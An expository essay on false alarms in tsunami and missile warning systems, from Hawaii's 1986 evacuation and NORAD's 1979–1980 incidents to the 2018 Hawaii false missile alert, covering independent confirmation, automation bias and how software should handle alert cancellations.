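In May 1986 a large earthquake in the Aleutian Islands led Hawaii to evacuate its coasts. The waves were less than two feet (60 centimetres) high and did no damage. NOAA describes the evacuation as needless and puts its cost at $40 million. The warning was a false alarm in the sense used here, because the waves were far weaker than it implied. An official quoted by the Honolulu Star-Advertiser insisted that it "was not a false alarm", since there had been real waves.

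Bernard, the creator of DART, argues for sensors between the Aleutians and Hawaii by pointing out that Hawaii's civil defence has an hour after a large Aleutian earthquake to decide whether to evacuate. A tsunami crosses about 700 kilometres of deep ocean in that hour, so a sensor within that distance of the source can report it before the deadline.

In November 2003, readings from the buoys' sensors showed that an earthquake had not produced a dangerous tsunami. Bernard, who invented the system, estimated in the Honolulu Star-Bulletin (2004) that an evacuation would have cost Hawaii $60 million to $70 million in lost productivity, compared with about $10 million to develop and install the buoys. He was assessing his own invention, and his estimate leaves out maintenance. Still, if there had been only a one in five chance that Hawaii would otherwise have evacuated, the expected saving from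 that one event would have been at least $12 million.

### California, 5 December 2024

The magnitude 7.0 Cape Mendocino earthquake struck at 10:44 a.m. Five minutes later, the National Tsunami Warning Center issued a warning that covered about 500 miles (800 kilometres) of coast and, by Owen's account, reached nearly five million people. An official told the Lost Coast Outpost that the first estimate had been magnitude 7.3, near the site of a 1992 earthquake that caused a three-foot tsunami. Lori Dengler, a tsunami specialist, told the North Coast Journal that the centre would not have issued a warning at magnitude 6.9.

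NOAA's *Cape Mendocino, California Tsunami, December 5, 2024* reports that schools in Pacifica and Arcata evacuated and that trains stopped running through the tunnel under San Francisco Bay. But the fault was strike-slip, and the tsunami was barely distinguishable from background noise at the nearest deep-ocean sensor. The gauge at Arena Cove recorded a peak of 9 centimetres at 11:46, and the centre cancelled the warning at 11:54.

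Berkeley Science Review's *The earthquake alert and the tsunami warnings of December 5th* (2025) argues that the warning should not have gone out. This argument is hard to accept for the coast nearest the earthquake, because the tsunami reached it within minutes, long before anyone could be sure of the fault type. Strike-slip earthquakes can also trigger landslides that cause tsunamis, as one did at Palu, Indonesia, in 2018, killing thousands.

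The criticism is stronger for San Francisco. The National Tsunami Warning Center (2024) expected the first wave there at 12:10, more than 80 minutes after the warning. It could have told the city to stand by, then decided whether an evacuation was needed once it knew the fault type and had readings from gauges farther north. Its alert zones made that difficult. Dengler says they follow boundaries drawn for weather, and there are only seven of these boundaries between San Diego and Canada. One is in Mendocino County and the next to the south is near Santa Cruz, so San Francisco shares a zone with coast much closer to the earthquake. NOAA (2026) has since published an advisory panel's review of the warning, with recommendations for a more targeted response.

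### Kamchatka, July 2025

The Pacific Tsunami Warning Center, which covers Hawaii, started at a lower alert level when a magnitude 8.8 earthquake struck off Kamchatka on 29 July 2025, at 23:24 UTC. The table combines the center's timelines, from McCreery's *PTWC Response as a US TWC* and *PTWC Response as a PTWS TSP*, with the National Tsunami Warning Center's timeline.

| Time after the earthquake | Message |
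|---|---|
| 9 minutes | Magnitude 8.0; threat to Russia and Japan; watch for Hawaii |
| 11 minutes | Advisory for the western Aleutians |
| 52 to 55 minutes | Magnitude 8.7; western Aleutians raised to a warning; watch as far as the Mexican border |
| 1 hour 18 minutes | Hawaii raised to a warning |
| 1 hour 43 minutes | First forecast for the whole Pacific |
| 2 hours 3 minutes | Advisory for the coast from British Columbia to Mexico |

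The Pacific centre raised Hawaii to a warning after a deep-ocean sensor confirmed the tsunami by recording a wave of 0.9 metres. Waves grow as the water becomes shallower. In the simplest approximation, their height increases by the fourth root of the ratio between the two depths, so a wave of 0.9 metres in water 4,000 metres deep would reach about 4 metres in water 10 metres deep if it did not spread out on the way.

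The first magnitude estimate for the 2025 Kamchatka earthquake was again too low, this time by a factor of 16 in energy. Places far from the source had more time to correct the error. New Zealand's monitoring service had no concern about a tsunami at magnitude 8.0 but changed its view at 8.7, while the waves were still hours away (GeoNet, *M8.8 Kamchatka Russia Earthquake and Tsunami*, 2025). *The 2025 Kamchatka tsunami and the power of preparedness*, by Baker, Pronina and colleagues, reports that five-metre waves reached Severo-Kurilsk, close to the source, within minutes. No revision could have reached people there in time. The Watchers (2025) reports waves of 1.2 metres at Crescent City in California and 0.8 metres at Adak in the Aleutians. Maui lifted its evacuation orders at 11:05 that night, nearly ten hours after the earthquake (Civil Beat, 2025).

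McCreery, who directs the Pacific centre, notes that the forecast best matching the deep-ocean readings assumed the wrong kind of fault movement. A model can match a few sensors and still be wrong about the cause, much as four arrival times can fit an earthquake in the wrong place. Official sources can also disagree. In *Tsunami Bulletin Number 001* (2025), the Japan Meteorological Agency warned that its estimates might differ from the Pacific centre's and told authorities to use the earlier arrival time. Software that subscribes to two feeds needs a similar rule in place before the feeds conflict.

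### Cancelling on a reading or on its absence

After the Philippine earthquake of 8 June 2026, gauges recorded a tsunami of up to 1.48 metres. The country's volcanology and seismology institute judged the waves too small to cause damage and cancelled its warning, according to Xinhua's *Philippines cancels tsunami warning* (2026). Indonesia, where the highest wave was 0.75 metres, ended its warning after four and a half hours, as AFP reports in Terra Daily's *Indonesia lifts tsunami warning after Philippines quake*. In Japan, a forecast of 1.48 metres would have been enough to justify a warning, so the decision to cancel depends on the local standard as well as the measurement.

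On 29 November, a magnitude 7.4 earthquake struck the western Aleutians at 18:07 local time. *Tsunami Warning Issued After 7.5-Magnitude Earthquake Strikes Alaska* (Hanson, 2026) reports that the centre's 18:14 bulletin forecast waves at Shemya at 18:46, Adak at 19:11 and Saint Paul at 20:41, with an update due within 30 minutes. The centre lowered the warning after about an hour and cancelled it at 20:00, with no tsunami reported. *The Magnitude 7.4 Aleutian Earthquake* (Alaska Earthquake Center, 2026) explains that the fault was strike-slip.

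Publishing arrival times in advance makes a calm sea informative. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance of a dangerous tsunami, and that a working gauge would fail to show one in 20 of them by the forecast time. If the gauge shows a normal sea level at that time, the chance falls to

(0.1 × 0.05) / (0.1 × 0.05 + 0.9) ≈ 0.6 per cent.

A calm gauge reading taken ten minutes before the wave is due is almost no evidence that the coast is safe. Nor is a gauge that has stopped reporting, since the tsunami may have destroyed it. The California cancellation of December 2024 included the statement "no tsunami observations are available to report", which could describe either a calm sea or a lack of data. Officials can also cancel a warning before the largest wave arrives, and in 2010 Chile withdrew one while its tsunami was still under way.

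### When it pays to act first

Acting on a first estimate makes sense when the action is easy to undo. The earlier rule for choosing between acting at once and waiting still applies, but *K*, the cost of starting an action and then undoing it, replaces the full cost of acting.

Suppose a warning has a 2 per cent chance of being right. If *K*, the harm from acting on a false warning, is a thousandth of the loss from ignoring a true one, as it might be for a short walk uphill, acting at once is better whenever a delay would add more than about 5 per cent of that loss. If *K* is a twentieth of the loss, waiting is always better. An AI agent that receives the same warning could reasonably hold a shipment for half an hour, but should not sell the cargo. *K* also grows with time, because a shipment on hold costs more each hour. The agent therefore needs to decide in advance what reading would allow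 it to release the shipment, when that reading is due, and what to do if it never comes.

The rule assumes that an early message makes people or machines act sooner, or at worst has no effect. But in 2011, many people had just felt violent shaking, which was reason enough to run, and the first message's forecast of a 3-metre tsunami may have persuaded those behind higher seawalls to stay. A warning that gave no height would have been safer for them.

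Software can make the same mistake with any instrument that has an upper limit. The quick Japanese method could not measure far above magnitude 8, so its 7.9 meant "7.9 or more". If a feed passes on only the number, an agent that compares 7.9 with a threshold of 8.5 will conclude that it doesn't need to act.

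## Missile-attack warnings and independent confirmation

A tide gauge can correct a seismic estimate because it measures the water rather than the ground, so the two instruments seldom go wrong for the same reason. Missile warning relies on the same principle. The American system uses satellites to detect the heat of a rocket motor, then ground sensors to detect the missile itself, and compares the two before anyone treats an attack as real.

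### Heat from space and echoes from the ground

*Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, by US senators Hart and Goldwater (1980), describes the order in which evidence of an attack arrives. Satellites detect the infrared light of a missile's burning motor shortly after launch, and software compares it with earlier Soviet launches. Radars detect a submarine-launched missile within minutes and an intercontinental missile several minutes later. The submarine-launched missile can also reach its target much sooner.

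Different things fool infrared satellites and radars. Sunlight on clouds can look like a rocket motor to a satellite, but it produces no radar echo. In 1960 an American radar in Greenland picked up echoes from the moon and reported a missile attack, according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012). An infrared satellite would not have confirmed that report, because the moon doesn't produce the sudden flare of a launch.

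A quorum of identical sensors gives little protection when something causes misleading readings on all of them, as the Philippine earthquake of June 2026 did in Japan. Missile warning uses a similar quorum, called stereo coverage, in which two infrared satellites watch an area from different angles. *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16* (Hayes, 2026) examines a 2011 US Strategic Command rulebook that requires stereo coverage for a full readiness rating in regional warning. A second angle helps to locate a launch and may expose a reflection that only one satellite can see, but both satellites detect only infrared light, so the same infrared source could mislead both.

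The rulebook, which newer rules may have replaced, requires warnings of an attack on North America to be unambiguous, and the coverage rating for those warnings depends on both infrared and radar. For shorter-range missiles aimed at forces overseas, it prioritizes speed and allows more false reports because those missiles arrive so soon.

Confirmation also requires a second sensor that can detect the threat. The Mitchell Institute (2022), an American air-power think tank, warns that ground radars cannot track new low-flying hypersonic missiles early enough to give warning. If a satellite detects one of these missiles and a ground radar does not, the radar result is poor evidence that the satellite is wrong.

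Even when both sensors agree, they establish only that a missile exists. In March 1980 a Soviet submarine exercise included four missile launches from near the Kuril Islands. Odom's *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning* (1980) reports that the possible impact points for one of the missiles included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. More sensors would only have confirmed that the launches were real. Officers ended the alarm after five minutes, when the tracks showed that the missiles would land in Kamchatka.

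When a reading looked suspicious, the command posts held telephone conferences about it at up to three levels. From January 1979 to June 1980 they held 3,703 routine conferences and another 147 about possible threats to North America. Hart and Goldwater list four cases that went to the second level, which brought in senior commanders. Two came from real objects in flight and two from faults in the warning system's computers. Nobody had ever convened a third-level conference, which would have included the president.

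### An exercise on the live screens, November 1979

On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, the joint US–Canadian air defence command in Colorado, showed a mass Soviet attack. The attack was a simulation generated by test software. Newspapers reported that someone had loaded the wrong tape, but the National Security Archive calls this a distortion, because the simulation had passed from a computer test into the live display and nobody could explain how. NORAD's commander later acknowledged that the failure could not be reproduced.

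A range limit or a plausibility check would have been little use, since the test's designers had meant the data to look like an attack. In *NORAD False Alarm*, Odom (1979) passed on a memorandum from the defence secretary, Harold Brown, explaining the episode to President Carter. NORAD's display showed more than 200 submarine-launched missiles on their way, but the satellites and radars themselves were working normally and detected none. The Pentagon and Strategic Air Command, which controlled the bombers and land-based missiles, received some sensor data directly as well as through NORAD. Staff at both noticed anomalies within a minute.

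An officer at the Pentagon's command centre convened a second-level conference, which judged the warning false. Brown wrote that this took less than six minutes from the first alarm. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* gives eight minutes from the appearance of the test data to NORAD's assessment, so the two figures may have different starting points.

By then ten fighters and the president's airborne command post had taken off, though the president was not aboard. Brown told Carter that no US nuclear force had gone to a higher state of alert. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* reports that missile crews did go on heightened alert and bomber crews went to their aircraft. Brown had better access to the facts, but he was also defending the system he ran.

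He assured Carter that the same thing could not happen again, because nobody could now connect the test computer to the main system without warning everyone concerned. NORAD had asked for a separate test computer before the incident but was refused for lack of funds.

The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *NORAD False Events* (1980) describes two more cases, within four months, in which test data passed as real. On 5 March, software at a new radar site matched a simulated target to a real one. The next day, an operator in Australia followed a mistaken instruction, set a switch to the wrong position and sent out test data as live. Staff recognised both errors at once. They had 72 hours' notice of the second test, and warning lights were on in the command centre.

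On 6 March, the position of a switch determined whether the system treated data as a test or as real. If every test record had carried an exercise mark, and every display had checked for it, a wrongly set switch would not have made a test look like an attack. NORAD eventually removed the route from tests to live warnings by moving testing to a separate site. The site cost $16 million, according to *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by GAO, Congress's audit office.

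### A message full of zeros, June 1980

NORAD continuously sent the other command posts a message to check that the lines worked. The message had the same format as an attack warning, with zeros where the numbers of missiles would go. In early summer 1980, a faulty 46-cent circuit began randomly replacing some of the zeros with 2s.

In the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), Brown told Carter that the first error, on 28 May, lasted six seconds and that staff ignored it. At 2:26 a.m. on 3 June, Strategic Air Command's screen showed two submarine-launched missiles, then more 18 seconds later. The command's staff telephoned NORAD, which had no sign of any launch. The duty controller still sent bomber crews to their aircraft to start the engines.

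All the command posts decided within minutes that the data was wrong, because the sensors had detected nothing, the numbers did not build up as they would in an attack, and each post was seeing different figures. But the incident went on for about half an hour. The Pentagon's duty officer convened a second-level conference, mainly to make sure everyone knew there was no threat. Under the standing procedure, such a conference also prepared the Pacific Command's airborne command post for take-off. Nobody stopped the aircraft in time, and it took off after NORAD's commander had confirmed that nothing was happening.

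Engineers then ran the computers in the same configuration to find the fault. On 6 June it reappeared while the command posts were still connected, and bomber crews started their engines again. A software change made after the first alarm to catch a repeat did not immediately detect this one. Brown later told Carter that the suspect circuit did not fail again in tests, although investigators still blamed it.

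Direct lines from the sensors to the command posts exposed this error. Having two kinds of sensor would not have been enough if all their data had come through NORAD. The faulty circuit came after the point where NORAD's computers analysed the readings, so it could have corrupted a report based on both satellites and radars. Independent confirmation therefore needs separate paths as well as different instruments, because a fault in a shared computer can corrupt the data from both.

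NORAD changed the line check to a format with no reference to missiles. It also installed a display of its outgoing messages, which its staff had previously been unable to see. Strategic Air Command told its duty officers to compare NORAD's report with the direct sensor data, under most conditions, before alerting the bombers.

Engineers added two software checks that catch different errors. One attaches a checksum, a number calculated from the contents of the message, so that the receiver can detect changes made in transit. But if a circuit turns a 0 into a 2 before the software calculates the checksum, the checksum will match the wrong message. The other check catches this error by comparing the outgoing message with the input data.

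Hart and Goldwater concluded that the United States had not been close to nuclear war, because trained people had judged the data correctly and only they could order a response. In 1985 GAO told Congress that forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". Both can be true, because a bomber can take off too early without attacking anyone. GAO also found that year that NORAD's false events had continued.

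### Sunlight on clouds, September 1983

On 26 September 1983 the Soviet Union's early-warning satellites reported five American missiles. Russia Matters, a website on US–Russian relations, traces the error to one satellite, Cosmos 1382, which had picked up sunlight reflected from cloud tops. The satellite worked, but the software classified the light as launches.

Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty at the satellite centre, reported to his superiors within minutes that the alarm was false. According to Physics Today, he later said his main reason was that the United States would not start a war with only five missiles. He also distrusted the satellite system, and the ground radars detected no missiles.

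The radars could not have confirmed or ruled out an attack in the first minutes. The Earth's curvature hides an object at an altitude of 1,000 kilometres from any radar more than about 3,400 kilometres away. North Dakota, which had a large missile field, is about 6,600 kilometres from north-western Russia. A missile launched from North Dakota would have flown some 3,000 kilometres, for perhaps ten minutes, before a radar in north-western Russia could detect it. An empty radar screen before then did not rule out an attack, just as a calm tide gauge does not rule out a tsunami before the wave is due. Petrov's first two reasons, neither of which came from an instrument, carried more weight.

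Engineers rewrote the program to filter out such reflections. The defence minister had a "stern conversation" with the system's chief designer, according to one semi-official history.

Accounts disagree most about what Petrov prevented. In the popular version, he stopped a nuclear war. Pavel Podvig, a specialist on Russian nuclear forces, argues on his site Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces (2022) that no launch would have followed whatever Petrov had said. The alarm went automatically to at least three higher levels, ending with the General Staff, and Podvig is certain that one of them would have recognised it as false. If none had, the leadership could have issued a preliminary command to prepare forces for retaliation, but Soviet planners expected to launch only after nuclear weapons had exploded on their territory.

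The argument is persuasive about procedure, and people who tell the popular version seldom address it. But the argument depends on frightened leaders keeping to the plan, which no event ever tested. A preliminary command would also have removed one barrier to a launch. Podvig accepts that nobody knows what would have happened if Petrov had confirmed the alarm, but still thinks he made the right call.

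### A real rocket, January 1995

On 25 January 1995, American and Norwegian scientists launched a large research rocket from Norway to study the northern lights. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *The Norwegian Rocket Incident (The Black Brant Scare)* (2022), Russian radar crews at Olenegorsk detected it. They were tracking a real rocket, and the mistake was about its purpose. Its path resembled that of a Trident missile fired from a submarine, and Russian planners feared that a single such missile might explode high up and blind their radars before a larger attack.

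The missing evidence was a written notice of the launch. The scientists had notified more than 30 countries, including Russia, but the notice never reached the radar crews. One Russian account says it gave the launch site but not the time, because that depended on the weather.

The rocket's track then contradicted the warning, since the rocket was heading for Spitsbergen and away from Russia. Several of the accounts collected in Russia Matters' *The Rocket Launch That Didn't Start a Nuclear War With Russia* (2020) say that the Russians resolved the matter quickly or within minutes, while one says the crisis lasted about half an hour. None of the accounts describes a change to the warning system afterwards.

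Accounts also disagree about who decided how to respond. President Boris Yeltsin said the day after the rocket launch that he had used his nuclear briefcase for the first time and had followed the rocket with his generals. A former CIA official called the incident the most dangerous moment of the missile age, while Podvig rated the danger at three out of ten. Podvig doubts that the alarm reached Yeltsin and finds it plausible that officials staged the briefcase scene the next day. A display of nuclear readiness suited Moscow because the war in Chechnya had damaged the army's reputation. Yeltsin's statement is therefore weak evidence that he had to decide whether to launch missiles.

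### What the reviewers knew

People recognised all four alarms as false, and the case for human review rests largely on episodes like these. But in three of the four, people relied on comparisons that software could also make.

| Alarm | What reviewers noticed | Could software check it? |
|---|---|---|
| November 1979 | Working sensors showed no missiles | Yes, by comparing the display with direct sensor data |
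| June 1980 | Command posts saw different numbers | Yes, by exchanging the numbers |
| September 1983 | Five missiles made no sense as a first strike | Only if designers had thought of it |
| January 1995 | The rocket was heading away from Russia | Yes, once the track was long enough |

Petrov's reasoning is the hardest to automate. A programmer could tell the software to ignore attacks of five missiles or fewer, but an enemy who learned the rule could send five. Petrov could consider the small number along with everything else he knew, including his doubts about the satellites.

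The software at the time lacked even the simpler checks. A person may also notice a fault that designers did not foresee and so wrote no check for. Brown made this argument to Carter in 1980, writing that another, unrelated malfunction might someday cause another false alert and that the country had to rely on people to catch it.

### Reasons not to rely on them

A person can cause a false warning, as an employee did in Hawaii in 2018, or believe one that a machine has produced. Robert Gates, a former defence secretary, wrote in his memoirs that William Odom, a military aide, woke President Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, at three in the morning to report an attack by about 250 Soviet missiles. A second call raised the number to 2,200. Brzezinski was convinced that the United States had to hit back and wanted confirmation that the bombers were taking off. The president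 would have had three to seven minutes to decide. One minute before Brzezinski meant to telephone him, Odom called again to say that other warning systems showed no attack.

Gates places the calls in November 1979, while Kimball (2019) dates them to 3 June 1980. The June date fits better, partly because that alarm began at 2:26 a.m. in Washington. The faulty circuit was also putting 2s among zeros, which would explain the report of 2,200 missiles, but not the report of 250. In addition, a National Security Archive headline quotes Odom as saying he monitored the June conference call. Whichever date is right, the senior official in the story did not doubt the warning until someone brought him evidence from another source.

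Experiments show the same tendency to defer. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick gave some volunteers in a simulated flight task a computer aid that was usually right. They missed events that the aid failed to point out, and followed its bad advice even when reliable instruments contradicted it. People without the aid did better at monitoring. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Horowitz and Kahn tested 9,000 adults in nine countries on an aircraft identification task. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it, those with a little more relied on it too heavily, and the effect levelled off among the most knowledgeable.

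Neither experiment used trained warning officers with a war at stake. Their results also appear to conflict with the laboratory studies in which operators ignored alarms, but most of those alarms were false. People seem to dismiss a machine that is often wrong and defer to one that is nearly always right, so a reviewer is least likely to catch an error when the system is very reliable.

Context can also mislead, because a crisis makes a false alarm more believable. If an alarm multiplies the odds of an attack by 1,000, it raises them from one in a million to one in a thousand, and an officer has good reason to wait. If a crisis had already raised the odds to one in a thousand, the same alarm would make an attack about as likely as not. Scott Sagan, a political scientist who studied the American incidents, argued that officers might have launched bombers or done worse if the false alarms had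 coincided with Soviet missile tests or serious political tension.

Five successes in the historical record cannot rule out a high failure rate. Reviewers who had a 45 per cent chance of misjudging each serious false alarm would still have a 5 per cent chance of getting all five right. The surviving accounts also favour success, because a failure that led to nuclear war might have left nobody to write about it. They can still include mistakes that someone else corrected, such as Brzezinski's.

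No real attack took place in these years, so an officer who dismissed every alarm without checking it would also have had a perfect record. The confusion that followed the false data of 3 June led Hart and Goldwater to ask whether the controllers could have dealt with a real attack if stray and erroneous data had come first.

### Keeping a person in the decision

Governments have promised to keep people in control of nuclear weapons. The 2022 US Nuclear Posture Review committed the country to keeping a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. A month later, a US defence act made it national policy that AI should not weaken the requirement for positive human action in carrying out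 a president's nuclear orders.

Even a very small human role can matter. If the Soviet Perimeter system, developed in the 1980s, lost contact with the leadership and detected nuclear explosions, a few officers in a bunker could launch rockets that would transmit firing orders to the missiles. In the American regional warning that Hayes describes, an operator in peacetime has to take two separate actions, such as pressing a button twice, to release a report. This keeps a slip of the hand from releasing one, but an operator who believes a false reading will take both actions. In a crisis, the site commander may reduce the requirement to one action.

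The American and Chinese commitments don't specify how much time a reviewer must have or require evidence from a separate channel, so an officer who reviewed a warning for one minute on a single screen would satisfy them.

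## Withdrawing a warning

During a drill at 8:07 a.m. on 13 January 2018, an employee of Hawaii's emergency management agency sent a false warning of an incoming ballistic missile to phones, televisions and radios across the state. The warning ended "THIS IS NOT A DRILL". Colleagues knew within a minute or two that it was false, but the agency took 38 minutes to send a correction through the same channels. Three days later the Japanese broadcaster NHK sent a false missile alert and corrected it within minutes.

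### How a drill became an alert

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American communications networks, investigated the Hawaii alert. Maui Now's *FCC Report* (2018) reproduces the agency's first findings. The night supervisor ran the drill without notice at the change of shift, to train staff for an attack at an awkward moment. The day supervisor thought the drill was only for the outgoing shift and was not there to oversee it. The night supervisor posed as the military's Pacific Command and played a recording over the phone. The recording began and ended with "exercise, exercise, exercise", but the middle came from the script for a real alert and included "this is not a drill".

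The officer at the alert terminal later wrote that only the second phrase had been audible. The officer picked the live alert from a menu that also contained the test version. The software displayed the same prompt it used for tests, "Are you sure that you want to send this Alert?" The officer clicked yes, and nobody else had to approve the alert before it went out.

*False Ballistic Missile Alert Investigation for January 13, 2018* (Oliveira, 2018), the state's own inquiry, reports colleagues' statements that this officer had confused drills with real events at least twice before. The officer refused to speak to the FCC, but its final report accepted that the officer believed the threat was real, according to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *FCC's final report on false missile alert cites human error*. If so, a clearer prompt would not have helped, because someone who believes a missile is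 coming will confirm a missile alert. A second officer would probably have stopped the alert, since the others on duty understood that the event was a drill.

### Where the 38 minutes went

The FCC's timeline divides the delay into four parts.

| Time | Minutes | What the agency did |
|---|---|---|
| 8:07 to 8:12 | 5 | Recognised the error and sent a cancellation |
| 8:12 to 8:27 | 15 | Contacted officials and broadcasters; posted on social media at 8:20 |
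| 8:27 to 8:31 | 4 | Chose a message type and consulted the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) |
| 8:31 to 8:45 | 14 | Wrote and issued the correction |

The cancellation at 8:12 stopped equipment from repeating the alert, so people whose phones had been off or out of range did not receive it. But the cancellation displayed no message, and the alert stayed on every phone that had already received it. The cancellation also took longer than it should have. Oliveira reports that the officer who had sent the alert did not respond when told to cancel it, so a colleague took over the mouse.

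The agency mistakenly believed it had to consult FEMA, which runs the gateway for American public alerts, before it could send a correction. Oliveira lists this among the causes of the delay, but it seems to have added only a few minutes. Once a FEMA employee answered the phone, everyone on the call agreed within 45 seconds. Staff took much longer to meet about a second message and then to prepare its few sentences. According to Oliveira's timeline, an official drafted and sent the correction at 8:32, but the public did not receive it until 8:45. The inquiry does not explain the gap. A slow phone network is an unlikely cause, since carriers had relayed the original alert within seconds.

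A ready-made correction would have saved time at both stages. Staff had practised the missile checklist 26 times, but the drill on 13 January was designed to end at step 7 of 20. The steps for standing down came last and covered only a real missile that was going to miss or had failed to arrive. Planners had already noticed that the checklist needed an "all clear" message. Civil Beat's *Hawaii's Emergency Warning Agency Needs an Overhaul* (2018) describes a second state review, which found that the agency had started its drills without a plan for cancelling an alert. The agency's director, Arthur Logan, admitted to senators that it had started before its plan was complete.

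The same day, the agency set up a faster way to send cancellations, and on 24 January it added an "all clear" option to the menu. It also wrote a correction template, suspended missile drills and required two officers to validate every alert and test. The FCC's *Report and Recommendations on Hawaii Emergency Management Agency* (2018) concluded that reasonable safeguards would have prevented both the alert and the delay. NPSTC's *FCC Releases Final Report on False Hawaii Missile Alert* (2018) lists the report's recommendations, which include separating live alerts from tests and writing procedures for false alerts in advance. The FCC also advised agencies to drop "This is not a drill" from their drills, according to WLRN's *FCC On Hawaii's Bogus Alert* (2018).

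### Sirens that seemed to confirm it

The false alert also set off warnings that the state did not control. A military duty officer who saw it on a phone sounded the sirens at Joint Base Pearl Harbor-Hickam and at a naval site in Wahiawa. An admiral explained in the Senate Commerce Committee's hearing record, *Hawaii False Missile Alert* (2025), that procedure required a check with a second duty officer first. A television station displayed a banner reading "PACOM confirms" (Pacific Command), which Representative Colleen Hanabusa attributed to the sirens.

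Pacific Command had detected no launch, and Logan had confirmed this with it by 8:10. But someone in Honolulu could have received a phone alert, heard a siren and seen a television banner, and taken them for three separate sources when all three came from one mouse click. Cancelling the phone alert did not silence the sirens, which the military had to switch off separately. Pacific Command's operations centre received neither the alert nor the cancellation, because its equipment could not receive text messages.

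### NHK's correction

NHK sent a false alert through its app and website at 6:55 p.m. on 16 January, saying that North Korea had probably launched a missile and urging people to take shelter. Bloomberg's *Japan broadcaster joins Hawaii in issuing false missile alert* (2018) puts the correction at 7 p.m., while DW's *Japan public TV sends false missile alert* (2018) gives a delay of about ten minutes. NHK blamed "a switching error", according to iMediaEthics' *Japanese public broadcaster NHK tweets fake North Korean Missile alert*.

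*Japanese Broadcaster Issues Erroneous Missile Alert* (Bach, 2018) reports that NHK corrected its false alert by sending another alert. The correction could therefore reach the same people as the mistake. NHK had an easier task than Hawaii because its false alert had a smaller reach, since its television channels did not carry it, and because sending news to an app is routine for a broadcaster. Hawaii's agency could have had that second advantage if it had prepared a correction and practised sending it.

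### What people did while they waited

Most Hawaii residents surveyed did not take shelter immediately. They looked for more information and watched what others were doing, according to the University of Georgia's *Don't panic*. This behaviour, which researchers call "milling", wastes time in a real attack but helps people find a correction. Representative Tulsi Gabbard quickly tweeted that the alert was an error, and 16 per cent of respondents said they had seen and shared the tweet.

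Corrections on social media did not reassure everyone. OC Weekly describes a study of Twitter posts in which anxiety kept rising after Gabbard and the state agency had posted corrections, even though 35,000 users retweeted them. Some people may have missed the corrections or not believed them. One user, still sheltering after twenty minutes, asked "who knows who's right?" People who tweet during an alert are not typical of everyone who receives one, but their doubt was reasonable because only the warning had come through an official emergency channel.

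The alert's effects outlasted its correction. *Public Health Emergency Risk Communication and Social Media Reactions* found that Twitter users at first asked whether the threat was real, and later blamed the people who had sent the alert and taken so long to correct it. *Death was not in the agenda for the day* (DeYoung, Sutton and colleagues, 2019) found that some people had felt fatalistic during the alert and had lingering symptoms of traumatic stress.

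### Linking a withdrawal to its warning

Software that receives a warning also needs to receive any correction as a message, because it cannot rely on news reports to learn that the warning was wrong. In the Common Alerting Protocol, the message format described earlier, every message has an identifier, a sender and the time it was sent. One example Google uses, a tsunami message from January 2013, has the identifier PAAQ-4-mg5a94. A later message that updates or cancels this one must name it in a field called "references", so that a receiving program can find the right warning among the hundreds it may hold.

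OASIS defines an update as a message that supersedes an earlier one and a cancel as one that repudiates a false alarm, but senders use both to end warnings. Google's *Event changes or expiration* recommends letting an alert expire by itself if possible. The second choice is an update marked "All Clear" that expires shortly afterwards, and the last is a cancel. Paulsen's *Clarify and standardize ways to cancel a CAP alert* explains that a cancel ends the whole message, whereas an update ends it through fields inside the message. Those fields are optional, so a program that looks for only one kind of ending will miss others. A note in OASIS's issue tracker describes "Cancel" as closer to "revoke" and suggests renaming it.

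The wording of a withdrawal matters more to a machine than to a person. If a flood warning was correct and the flood is over, an agent should resume deliveries but keep its record of the flood. If the warning was false from the start, the agent also has to correct the record and reconsider every decision based on it. An agent can't tell which to do if the cancel message doesn't include a reason.

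### How a withdrawal fails to arrive

Hawaii's tweets reached some people but contained no reference that would let software match them to the alert. The cancellation at 8:12 let equipment that handled cancellations act 33 minutes before the public received the correction, but people saw nothing. A sender therefore needs to issue both a cancellation that software can process and a new message that people can read, and both should go wherever the warning went.

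A cancellation can also arrive before the warning it cancels. If a program discards the cancellation, it will act on the withdrawn warning when that arrives. The program should store the unmatched cancellation for a while and check new warnings against it. A correction sent to people should also state what the alarm was about, because "false alarm" means little to anyone who missed the first message.

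Some machines process alerts but not cancellations. A siren controller might start on an alert and run until someone switches it off, and an agent might have a rule for closing a depot but none for reopening it. Tests that stop once the alert arrives will not reveal the missing step. Hawaii's drill had a similar gap, because it stopped before the steps for standing down.

An expiry time limits the damage when a cancellation gets lost. A sender could set each warning to expire after 30 minutes and renew it every ten minutes while the danger lasts. A false warning would then end within half an hour once the sender stopped renewing it, even if no cancellation arrived. A real warning would lapse early only if three renewals in a row got lost. If each renewal had an independent 10 per cent chance of getting lost, the chance of losing all three would be one in a thousand. But a disaster that cuts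 a communications line will block all three, so software should not treat an expired warning as proof that the danger has passed.

### When a warning may be withdrawn

The Japan Meteorological Agency's rule is that it may cancel an earthquake warning only if there was no earthquake. The rule is practical because data from neighbouring stations can usually show within seconds whether there was one, while the strength of the shaking stays uncertain until it arrives. An estimate that falls may also rise again, as it did off Sanriku in April 2026.

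The October 2026 withdrawal broke this rule as written but was consistent with its purpose, because by then the forecast was unlikely to prove right. The agency could cover such cases by also allowing a cancellation when there is no earthquake that could cause the forecast shaking.

Chile made the opposite mistake on 27 February 2010, after a magnitude 8.8 earthquake. The first waves reached Valparaiso about 34 minutes later, according to NOAA's *Tsunami Event*. IODE's *Chilean tsunami crosses entire Pacific Ocean* (2010) reports that gauges confirmed a tsunami, measuring 1.3 metres at Valparaiso and 2.3 metres at Talcahuano. The Chilean navy's warning service still cancelled the national warning while waves were arriving, which gave people who had fled uphill an official reason to go back. The Pacific Tsunami Warning Center extended its warning more than three hours after the earthquake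 and widened it to the whole Pacific an hour later.

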